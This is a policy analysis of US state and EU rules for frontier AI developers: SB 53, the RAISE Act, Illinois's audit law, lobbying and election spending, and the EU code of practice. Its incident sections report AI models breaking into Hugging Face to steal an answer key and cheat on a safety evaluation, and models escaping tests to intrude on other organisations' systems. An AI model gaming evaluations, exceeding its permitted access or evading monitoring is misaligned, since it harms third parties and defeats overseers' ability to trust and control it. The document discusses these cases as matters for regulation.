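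OpenAI answered that the watchdog had misread the framework. The company said the framework required the safeguards only when high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" the ability to work autonomously over long periods. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the safety report published with the model. The attorney general apparently hasn't brought a case under SB 53, over this complaint or any other.

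In a more serious incident in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, trying to steal an answer key so they could cheat on a safety evaluation. The intrusion went on for days and involved more than 17,000 separate actions, according to a letter from several state attorneys general to OpenAI (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* cites a Politico report that the break-in fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules.

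The definitions suggest why, since nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. Under SB 1047, developers would have had 72 hours to report a model acting on its own, other than at a user's request, if the event demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm. The break-in would have had a good chance of meeting that test.

On 21 August OpenAI's global affairs team said that SB 53 should go further. An expert who spoke to Fortune (2026) suspected mixed motives. A stricter law might help prevent a disaster, but it could also hinder OpenAI's competitors, and the request made the company look responsible a month after its models had hacked another firm. OpenAI had also just been through the kind of incident that a stricter law would cover, so it knew better than most of its rivals what reporting one would involve.

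Separately from SB 53, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions from OpenAI in return for letting it restructure, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors the deal. One requires directors to consider only OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity when they decide on safety and security. On paper this is stricter than SB 53, but it applies only to OpenAI.

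### Can a company rewrite its way out?

SB 53 sets no minimum level of safety, and a company may change its safety framework whenever it likes. If the change is material, the company must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it doesn't need the state's approval. The wording seems to allow a company to loosen a rule, release a model under the looser rule and publish the change up to 30 days later, although a court might hold the company to the version that was public at the time.

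A company can't excuse an earlier violation by rewriting its framework, and it can't lie about what it did. If it loosens its rules, it has to do so in public, where employees, journalists and investors can object, which has some value. Under SB 53, xAI would have had to publish a reason for cutting the thresholds from its framework in 2025.

Companies can also limit their duties without rewriting anything. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Two months later, it changed the voluntary document to drop its promise to pause. A company can thus make its bolder promises in a document separate from its legal framework.

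OpenAI's reply to the Midas Project suggests a simpler method, in which a company writes an ambiguous rule and explains what it meant after someone complains. OpenAI may have been sincere about GPT-5.3-Codex, but an outsider can't tell, and the attorney general would have to persuade a court that the company had misread its own document. SB 1047 would have made that defence much harder by requiring a protocol that a third party could readily check. Legislators could add that requirement to SB 53 without bringing back the liability or the release ban that companies fought hardest.

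## New York, Illinois and the money spent on elections

In June 2025, while California was still working on SB 53, New York's legislature passed a bill closer to the one Newsom had vetoed. Alex Bores, a member of the State Assembly and former computer engineer, and State Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. This version would have barred companies from releasing models that posed certain risks, according to a comparison of state bills by the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank. It would also have made developers disclose more about their safety work and report incidents.

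The version that takes effect on 1 January 2027 has no such bar. By the time Governor Kathy Hochul signed it, Bores was running for Congress. The AI industry later spent more on his primary than on any other race of 2026.

### How New York came to copy California

A New York governor can sign a bill on the promise that legislators will pass a second bill with agreed changes, known as chapter amendments. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* relays reports that Hochul threatened either to replace the whole text with California's law or to veto the bill. Bores and Hochul then negotiated a compromise. Hochul signed the original bill on 19 December 2025 and the amendments on 27 March 2026, so the stronger text was law for three months but never took effect.

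In her signing memorandum, Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The complaint has some merit, but the amendments added no test for when a model is too dangerous to release. They left each company to write its own thresholds, as California does.

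The technology industry also pressed for changes. Andrews, writing for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that the cuts followed this pressure, which conflicted with the sponsors' wish for stronger guardrails. Hochul faced pressure from Washington as well. Eight days before the signing, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstructed a light national standard, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). A law that matched California's was easier to defend against the charge that every state was setting its own rules.

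The amendments removed the bar on releases and changed who has to comply. The original bill defined large developers by their spending on computing power. The final version uses annual revenue above $500 million, as National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) explains, so a laboratory with ample investment but few customers would escape the heavier duties. The maximum fine for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million, the same cut California's legislators had made to SB 53.

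The remaining requirements are mostly about disclosure, as in California. Large developers must publish a safety framework every year, and frontier developers of any size must publish a report before deploying a new model. Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* notes that companies may black out some details to protect trade secrets or security.

Hochul's threat had made California's law the fallback, so Bores could bargain for little except additions to it. New York got two. Developers must report a serious incident within 72 hours, whereas California generally allows 15 days, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, will oversee the law. The office could matter more than the deadline because California has no equivalent. But New York's law has no protections for whistleblowers.

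IAPP called New York's change of course a rapid example of the "Sacramento Effect", in which other states copy California. It is also an indirect case of the template effect, because California modelled its law on the companies' own practice.

### Illinois adds an auditor

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. Most of it comes from the California and New York laws, but it also requires large frontier developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) points out that neither of the earlier laws requires this.

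The audits start on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The law sets requirements for the auditor's competence, screening out conflicts of interest and publishing a report, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The law also requires an anonymous internal channel for employees to raise concerns and lets employees use the state attorney general's Workplace Rights Hotline.

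With OpenAI's support, Illinois adopted a provision that California's legislators had cut from SB 53 to placate its opponents, and set it to begin two years earlier than California's would have. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* (2026) reported that Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, was pleasantly surprised by OpenAI's endorsement.

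An annual audit would probably have helped in the dispute over what OpenAI's framework required for GPT-5.3-Codex. An auditor would have had to commit to an interpretation in writing, and a company that expected this would have a reason to write more clearly. But the auditor checks compliance with rules that the company mostly writes itself. If a company promises in its framework to act when a model gives "meaningful uplift" to weapon makers, the auditor can confirm that the company ran its tests and followed its procedure. SB 315's audit duty doesn't clearly cover whether the company chose a sensible threshold.

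The developer also chooses and pays the auditor. Screening for conflicts of interest addresses obvious abuses, such as an auditor with a stake in the company, but does less to stop auditors from going easy on a paying client. Bova and colleagues wanted to counter that temptation with a financial penalty for missed violations. Illinois will instead depend on the auditors' reputations, in a market where only a handful of companies buy audits.

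| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025, amended March 2026 | July 2026 |
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reports of serious incidents | Yes, usually within 15 days | Yes, within 72 hours | Yes |
| Who checks compliance | No dedicated body | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Independent auditor, from 2028 |
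| Whistleblower protections | Yes | No | Yes |

Observers disagree about whether the three states' laws are a patchwork. Levi and colleagues, who advise companies, say they are. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argued that New York's law avoided adding to a patchwork because it matched existing rules. Carnegie's description seems closer for the largest developers, because a company that publishes one careful framework, reports incidents within three days and hires an auditor will have done most of what all three states require.

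### Lehane's "reverse federalism"

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, has a plan he calls "reverse federalism" for turning these similar laws into a national one. Politico described it in May 2026 as a backup, adopted when the industry's push for a friendly federal law was failing. OpenAI would lobby a "critical mass" of states to pass AI safety laws that the industry could accept. Once those states had agreed on an approach, Congress could adopt it.

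In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) says states should copy the requirements for a safety framework with published risk assessments, reports of serious incidents, and independent audits. Lehane argues that states that go further risk "policy creep", and that they should leave significant national security risks and highly technical reviews to federal experts. This would leave states handling the paperwork while the federal testing centre examines the models.

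The last step is preemption. In June 2026, OpenAI published a blueprint that would write the three state laws into federal law and then override the states, according to a summary by the Institute for Security and Technology (2026). The plan was plausible, since a bipartisan draft bill in Congress that month already followed the three laws closely, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The states also have some influence of their own. Illinois lawmakers estimated that the three make up about 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026).

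It is hard to tell how much of the convergence OpenAI caused. Lehane counts California and New York as successes, but OpenAI had asked Newsom for alternatives to complying with SB 53, and Hochul had her own reasons to prefer California's text. Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, thinks the three laws look intentionally coordinated, but that would fit coordination among legislators as well as it fits OpenAI's influence. Illinois is the strongest evidence of that influence, since the company backed the state's law before Pritzker signed it.

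The plan would combine the template effect with forestalling. So far, states have gradually strengthened California's law as they copied it. New York added a faster deadline and an oversight office, and Illinois added audits. A federal law that adopted the current text and overrode the states would keep those additions and extend them to the whole country, but it would also prevent states from strengthening the rules further. If the audits turned out to be too weak, or if another incident like the Hugging Face break-in fell outside the definitions, only Congress could fix the problem, and it has failed to pass such a law in three years of trying.

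Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic opposes a federal law that cancels state safety laws unless the replacement is at least as strong, according to Gao (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*. It also supports letting the government block a dangerous model, which none of the three states now does. Google has proposed an industry-backed body, under federal supervision, to verify voluntary safety audits. OpenAI's argument for uniformity is fair, since fifty states might each want their own form, but it is weaker because the three states that have acted wrote nearly the same law.

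### Who paid for the campaigns

The same disagreement came up in the congressional elections of November 2026. Most of the money went through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with a candidate. Super PACs must report their donors and spending to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). But certain non-profits can give to a super PAC without naming their own donors, so the filings don't always show who the money originally came from.

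**Leading the Future** wants light regulation and a single federal framework that overrides state laws. It launched in August 2025 and spends through Think Big, which works in Democratic races, and American Mission, which works in Republican ones. It later added Building the Future, which supports candidates who favour data centres. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave at least $25 million between them. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of a tracker that the writer Molly White builds from FEC filings, reports these donations and puts the network's spending at $37.6 million across 50 races.

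**Public First**, which wants stronger safeguards, also has an arm for each party. By 1 December the two arms had spent $26.4 million. The Democratic arm had spent $18.5 million, according to Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* (2026), and the Republican arm $7.9 million, according to Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026). About four-fifths of what they had raised by the end of September came directly from Public First Action, a non-profit that doesn't have to name its donors.

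Anthropic has disclosed giving Public First Action $20 million. Its employees gave the network's super PACs another $3.2 million, including $1 million from Amodei, according to filings totaled in Citation Needed's *Public First*. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that Anthropic barred the non-profit from spending the company's money on elections. This condition is weaker than it seems, because a gift that pays for a group's other work can free other donors' money for campaigns. The filings can't show whether that happened, since the other donors are secret.

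Meta has its own committees, among them the American Technology Excellence Project. They concentrate on state elections, so federal totals largely miss them.

Leading the Future's disclosures are also in dispute. In May, the Campaign Legal Center (2026), a watchdog, filed a complaint with the FEC alleging that Think Big and American Mission, two committees tied to the group, were unlawfully hiding who actually received their money. If the allegation is right, the committees' filings are more reliable on how much they spent than on where the money went.

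In *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*, White (2026) calculated from filings up to 3 November that all AI super PACs together spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. About $50 million of it was meant to help Democrats and $29 million to help Republicans. Nearly half of the Democratic money was spent by the two networks fighting each other over Alex Bores, so the totals don't show that the industry favors Democrats.

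### The race in New York's 12th district

Bores ran in the June 2026 Democratic primary for the Manhattan seat that Jerry Nadler was giving up. Think Big spent $8.16 million against him, according to Transformer's *Think Big* (2026). He was the only candidate it paid to oppose. Bores had sponsored a law that OpenAI's policy chief would soon present as part of a national model. OpenAI did not donate to Think Big, but its president was one of the largest donors.

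Public First's Democratic arm responded by spending $15.03 million to support Bores, more than half of what the network's two party arms spent in the whole cycle. One filing, Jobs and Democracy PAC's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026), records $421,789 of television and digital advertising for Bores in early June.

Bores lost to Micah Lasher with 35% of the vote to Lasher's 39%, and Jack Schlossberg came third with 11%, City & State (2026) reported.

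Leading the Future got the result it wanted, but its spending may not have caused it. Lasher was Nadler's chosen successor, and a super PAC backed by Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million on Lasher's behalf, according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*. Bores also lost despite having nearly twice as much AI money behind him as against him. The attacks may even have helped Bores by making a state legislator nationally known, as Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) observed. The margin was four points, so any of these factors could have decided the race.

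Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, so the district did not reject AI regulation by choosing him. Leading the Future kept one advocate of regulation out of Congress, but the candidate who won was also an advocate.

### What November can tell us

Leading the Future grew cautious after the primary. It spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Its largest bet on a competitive race was on Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina, whom it supported with $5.2 million, including spending on her primary runoff. Graham lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". On the same day, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

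Public First had mixed results as well. It spent about $600,000 against Gabe Evans, a Republican congressman from Colorado, who lost his seat. It also spent $960,000 to help Rhett Marques, a Republican in Alabama, through a primary, but he lost in November. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) lists both.

None of this measures the effect of the money. A committee that backs candidates who are certain to win will have a high success rate even if its advertisements achieve nothing. The crypto industry's main network, on which Leading the Future modelled itself, claimed a success rate of roughly 92% this year. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) broke down that figure and found that the network's candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites and 10 of the 18 competitive races.

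The losses are just as hard to interpret. Democrats also won Senate seats in Kansas, Texas and Iowa, so Graham was probably vulnerable with or without AI money, and Public First may have contributed little to Evans's defeat. Researchers would need to compare similar races with and without the spending to isolate its effect, which is difficult because the committees choose races partly by who is likely to win.

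In October OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. He may be right about winning elections, but a campaign like the one against Bores can also work by frightening legislators it never targets. Bores warned before the primary that the spending would deter other lawmakers, Newsday reported. Legislators in other states now know that sponsoring an AI bill could bring $8 million of hostile advertising, and any bills they decide not to introduce as a result will not appear in any filing.

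The Illinois legislature passed SB 315 while Leading the Future was attacking Bores, which is slight evidence against this fear. But OpenAI had endorsed that bill. A better test will come when a legislator proposes something the large developers oppose, such as a ban on releasing dangerous models.

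## The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI

Most of the leading AI developers have signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, promising to release a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. No American state has a law that stops a company from releasing a dangerous model. Companies, researchers and campaigners helped to draft the European code, which explains how to comply with the AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but the Act binds companies whether they sign or not.

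### A voluntary code under a binding law

The AI Act has rules for "general-purpose AI models", which can do many different tasks. Since 2 August 2025, a company that puts a new one on the EU market has had to document it, inform the businesses that build on it, adopt a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of its training data.

Developers of the most capable models have further duties, because the Act treats these models as posing "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. The developer must notify the Commission, test the model, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

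The Act doesn't specify which tests are enough, or how small a risk must be before a model can be released. The code supplies that detail in three chapters, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The transparency and copyright chapters apply to every provider, while the safety and security chapter applies only to the few companies with systemic-risk models.

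The Commission says the code creates no obligations beyond those in the Act. This is legally correct, but the Commission and the member states have also endorsed the code as an adequate way to comply with the Act. Few companies will do more than is adequate, so whoever influenced the code also influenced how much the law requires in practice.

A company that signs the code has an easier relationship with its regulator. The European Commission promises to concentrate on whether signatories follow the code, and in the first year it treated them as acting in good faith even if they had not yet carried out every measure. A company that doesn't sign has to show in other ways that it complies with the Act, for instance with a "gap analysis" comparing its own measures with the code's. It can also expect more requests for information and for access to its models. Under the Act, the Commission must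 take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

The law firm Crowell & Moring warned in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the AI Act. A signatory can withdraw from the code at any time, but the Act still applies to it.

Companies could not have avoided common rules by letting the talks fail, either, because the Act allowed the Commission to write them itself if no adequate code was ready by 2 August 2025. Segerson and Miceli's model of voluntary agreements suggests that a threat this credible should produce a fairly demanding agreement. The law had already passed, so companies could no longer forestall it, and their best remaining option was to lobby over the details.

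### Thirteen experts and a thousand participants

The Commission started the process in July 2024, and the AI Office appointed 13 independent experts to chair it, including Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who also led the *International AI Safety Report*. The experts published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025 and the final text on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks after the legal deadline.

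The European Commission has put the number of participants at over 1,000 in *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) and at over 1,400 elsewhere. They included companies, academics, copyright holders and civil society groups. By the Commission's count, the experts worked through more than 1,600 written submissions and the feedback from 40 workshops.

Model providers also had their own workshops, which the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists among the chairs' sources of feedback. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, objected to this in April 2025. Together with the German group LobbyControl, it concluded from interviews and lobbying papers that technology companies had "enjoyed structural advantages" and had weakened the rules for advanced AI (Euronews, 2025).

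Some separate meetings with developers were hard to avoid. Developers know best whether a proposed test is practical, and a code that none of them signed would have been little use. But a developer can exaggerate how impractical a test is, and in a workshop for developers there may be nobody with a reason to contradict the claim.

Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) complained in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the imbalance got worse towards the end, when the Commission gave a few leading American companies privileged access. The American government also lobbied, and its mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter opposing the draft.

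Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl also objected to conflicts of interest involving outside consultants whom the Commission had hired to help run the drafting process. When the Commission didn't respond to their satisfaction, they prepared a formal complaint to the European Ombudswoman, according to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025).

### What companies weakened and what survived

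In a confidential lobbying paper, Meta called the second draft of the code "regulatory overreach" and a significant threat to AI innovation in the EU. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes the paper.

The code's second draft, from December 2024, required every signatory to assess large-scale illegal discrimination as a systemic risk. The third draft, three months later, moved it to a list of additional risks that companies could choose to consider. That list also included other threats to fundamental rights and democracy.

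The politicians who had negotiated the AI Act objected. In *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*, Benifei and Artigas (2025) and several colleagues argued to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, that companies "must mandatorily assess and mitigate" these risks. They asked her to reject the code if it did not reflect this.

They got part of what they wanted. In the final code, every signatory must assess four risks:

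- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over a model
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

A company must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but it decides for itself whether its model poses any. Discrimination was dropped from the list of risks that every company must consider, and it was never restored.

The change followed Meta's complaint, but it is unclear whether lobbying caused it, because there was also a respectable legal argument for it. The Act defines systemic risk as specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and small, old models can discriminate against job applicants just as new ones can.

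The third draft required developers to have outsiders assess a systemic-risk model before release unless the model was safe enough to qualify for an exception. CCIA, the trade association that had also opposed California's SB 1047, called these assessments burdensome. The final code still requires outside evaluators to test the model in addition to the company's own staff.

A company can skip the outside tests if its model is at least as safe as a suitable reference model, or if it tried early on to find qualified evaluators and failed. The second exception may be important. Christoph (2026) notes in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that very few independent evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models.

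Even with these exceptions, the requirement goes further than California's law, which only requires a company to disclose how much it involved outsiders. In IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*, Benifei said the final text made concessions to the providers but secured provisions on rights and copyright.

### What the code takes from the companies and what it adds

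The safety chapter is another example of the template effect. It requires each signatory to have a "Safety and Security Framework" like the ones Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already written for themselves, but each signatory still chooses its own levels of risk.

The code tightens several parts that companies had left loose. Risk levels must be measurable, which should rule out thresholds based on undefined phrases such as "meaningful uplift". A company must plan to protect its models from insiders as well as outside thieves. Anthropic had dropped protection against sophisticated insiders from its own standard two months before the code came out. A company that does not find a model's systemic risks acceptable can't go ahead until it has reduced them.

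The Seoul commitments of 2024 contained a similar promise to hold back, but nobody had the job of checking it. Under the code, the AI Office receives the company's framework and a report on each new model, including the company's reasons for thinking the risks acceptable, though the public may get only a summary. The report is normally due by the time the model goes on the market. The company doesn't have to wait for approval, so customers may be using the model before the office has finished reading the report.

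Signatories must also report serious incidents involving their models. The deadlines run from when the company learns of its model's involvement:

| Type of incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

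Under the code, a cybersecurity breach can count as a serious incident even if nobody is hurt. This differs from SB 53, which seems not to have covered the break-in at Hugging Face.

The code also requires a company to decide who oversees systemic risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors the work, and who provides assurance that the arrangement functions. The assurance requirement fills a gap, since seven of the 12 companies in SaferAI's study of safety frameworks had scored zero on internal audit. The code's wording leaves room for dispute, and in October 2026 the Commission published a legal study, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), to work out how companies should interpret it.

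The code still leaves the central judgement to the company. The company must decide whether the risk is acceptable, document the decision and defend it to the AI Office, but the code sets no limit on how much risk is acceptable. It does at least give someone with legal powers an opportunity to ask for the reasoning.

### Who signed

The Commission lists twenty-one companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the list. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) gave a higher number on 1 August, but all the well-known companies it named are still on the list.

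Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said that Europe was heading down the wrong path on AI. He argued that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act.

Kaplan had a point about outside testing, because the Act mentions independent external testing only as one way of evaluating a model, while the code makes it the normal requirement. But this better supports complying by another route, which the Act allows, than calling the whole code an overreach. Meta may also have had its own reason to worry about a duty to withdraw dangerous models, because it had released its leading models with open weights and could not recall the copies.

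xAI said it supported AI safety and would sign that chapter, but that other parts of the Act and the code were very harmful to innovation and the copyright provisions clearly went too far. As a result, it has to show in some other way that it complies with the rules on transparency and copyright.

In August 2025, xAI removed the specific capability thresholds from its own framework, although it had announced only weeks earlier that it would sign a chapter requiring measurable risk levels. The Commission was then giving signatories time to adjust, and that period is now over.

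Google signed the code although it shared some of Meta's and xAI's objections. Its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, warned that the code could slow the development of AI in Europe, depart from EU copyright law and expose trade secrets. Google apparently valued the Commission's trust more than the freedom to comply in its own way.

That calculation depends on the AI Office treating signatories and non-signatories differently. Christoph argues that if the office visibly scrutinizes non-signatories more, Meta will have a clear reason to reconsider. If it doesn't, signing will mostly give a company more work. The Commission has not disclosed which companies it has questioned about safety, apart from OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which signed.

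### Why only half of the Act was delayed

A week before the code came out, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral AI, asked the Commission for a two-year pause on the rules for general-purpose models and on separate rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, scoring borrowers or marking exams.

They got roughly half of it. A later law, the AI Omnibus, postponed the high-risk rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products the EU already regulates. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) confirms that the model rules went ahead, and the AI Office could enforce them from 2 August 2026.

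The code was probably one reason for the difference. The Commission had tied its proposed delay to the technical standards for high-risk systems, which companies needed to know how to comply. Those standards were not ready. Model developers had no official standards either, but they had the code. The voluntary code therefore seems to have helped a binding rule take effect on time.

The model rules also include a delay for models already on the market before 2 August 2025, which have until August 2027 to comply. The delay matters less every month, because the leading developers have since released new models.

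### Small staff, large powers

Christoph describes the AI Office's powers as a sequence that starts with requests for documents and information. If these aren't enough, or if the office's scientific panel warns of a systemic risk, the office can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that can extend to the source code. If it finds a violation or a serious risk, it can require safeguards and, at the extreme, restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

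Before taking the later steps, the office can open a "structured dialogue" with the company. If the company offers to fix a systemic risk, the Commission can make that voluntary commitment legally binding on the company and close the matter. Competition regulators use a similar procedure, and it would suit a small office that lacks the resources for years of litigation. It would also let the company write the first version of its own remedy.

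The maximum fine of 3% of worldwide annual turnover would be more than €9 billion for Alphabet. The alternative maximum of €15 million applies only to companies with turnover below €500 million. Article 101 of the Act also applies the 3% ceiling to refusing information or access, although Christoph gives a ceiling of 1% for those violations.

The evaluation unit's 36 staff are few for powers like these. Earlier in the year, 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Pour Demain, a think tank whose report Christoph cites, recommended having at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models. The AI Omnibus has also given the office new work, such as supervising AI products that run on a model made by the same company.

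The office can draw on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, and Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, advises it on testing. The office has also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers and another for businesses that build on a developer's model. The whistleblower channel could matter more than a few extra inspectors, since employees know about problems that never appear in a report.

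### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with extra questions for developers of systemic-risk models. According to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, the requests ended a period of very cooperative supervision.

Virkkunen explained the requests two days later in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how developers stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety advice from outsiders, and how they monitor the use of a model after release. She didn't name the companies, but said the Commission hadn't sent the request to every provider because it was already in close contact with some.

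Separately, the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they complied with the copyright rules. Some of them had not published the required summary of training data or had ignored informal questions. Euractiv had earlier found that many developers provided only sketchy summaries or none. Some may not have had to publish one yet, because their models were old enough for the 2027 deadline. But for a year the summary was compulsory for new models while nobody could fine a company for leaving it out, and a fair number of companies seem to have left it out for that reason.

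According to Euractiv, a company that doesn't answer a request receives a second, and it risks a fine only if it ignores that one too.

### Questions about the summer's incidents

dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on 9 October that the Commission had sent requests that month to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had escaped from tests during the summer and broken into other organisations' systems. Both companies had volunteered some documents, but the AI Office judged these insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

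By November the Commission also wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had changed its risk assessment and security in response. It asked about reports that new frontier models are getting technically harder to monitor. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) relays these questions from the news site Rapporteur.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations and could open them that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The AI Office has not yet announced a fine or restricted a model under these rules.

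The companies have a serious legal defence because the Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the incidents happened during tests. Lawyers were already disputing whether the Act applied to the incidents when *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported on the first requests.

The Commission has at least two possible answers. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and an agent that attacks another company's servers is in practice operating in those conditions, although its developer never meant it to. Alternatively, if the company was already selling the model or later sold it, the Commission could argue that the company's duty to assess systemic risk covers the model's whole life, including internal research. Stanciuc reports that the case may rest on such a failure to assess risk.

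I expect the second argument to matter more in future cases, because developers often use their most capable models internally before selling them.

If it fails, a company could have to give the EU a full risk assessment for the model it sells but nothing for a stronger one it runs in-house.

### The open letter on self-declaration

In November 2026, three AI policy groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, sent an open letter to the leaders of the EU's member states. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell joined them. They asked the EU to follow up its information requests with every step the Act allows, including evaluations, fines and removal from the market. According to Uuk's summary, they also argued that the most demanding duties still depend on what developers declare about themselves, and that the EU needs to be able to verify those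 declarations.

They are largely right about how the system works. Besides judging its own risks, the developer picks the outside evaluators and calculates how much computing power it used, a figure that helps determine whether the heavier duties apply.

The code is still an improvement on a promise with no law behind it. Companies assess themselves under the code, as chemical companies did under Responsible Care, but the AI Office can demand their files and fine them for misleading answers. No official had those powers over Responsible Care members. Employees can also alert the AI Office to what it should investigate.

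The office has difficulty knowing when to investigate. It could tell that OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents were insufficient partly because the incidents were already in the news. If a company ran a weak test for biological weapons and got a reassuring result, nothing would appear in the news, and the company's report might look complete.

The letter's signatories want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results. The AI Office could do this by rerunning only a few tests, chosen after the company had submitted its results so that the company could not know in advance which ones would be checked. A company of Alphabet's size could be fined up to €9 billion, so even a 5% chance of getting caught would mean an expected penalty of up to €450 million.

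The actual fine would be much lower, because regulators rarely impose the maximum. Christoph points out that the Commission's early cases under the Digital Services Act, its law for large online platforms, produced no fines in their first year. But those cases did persuade some platforms to take the rules more seriously, and a few surprise retests of frontier models might do the same without overstretching a 36-person unit.

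## The fight in Washington over overriding state laws

The EU's AI Office supervises frontier developers in 27 countries under a single law. In the United States, only California, New York and Illinois have binding safety laws written for these developers, and Congress could override them. President Trump and Republicans in Congress have tried to override state AI laws since 2025, at first without replacing them with any safety rules. Later proposals paired the override with real federal duties, but none had passed when Democrats won both the House and the Senate in November 2026.

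### Floors and ceilings

A federal law can set a floor, which states may exceed, or a ceiling, which they may not. Suppose Congress required large developers only to publish a safety framework. If this rule were a ceiling, it would cancel the annual audits that Illinois will require from 2028. If it were a floor, it would keep the audits in place and extend the duty to publish to the 47 states that have no such law.

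Whether states can add to a federal law also affects who writes the next rule. If they can, a company that defeats a bill in Congress may still face a similar one in California or New York; otherwise, it only has to win in Washington.

A demanding federal ceiling is harder to judge. It could raise the standard across the country at once but then keep it fixed while AI changes. The ceiling would do less damage if a federal agency could update the rules without another vote in Congress.

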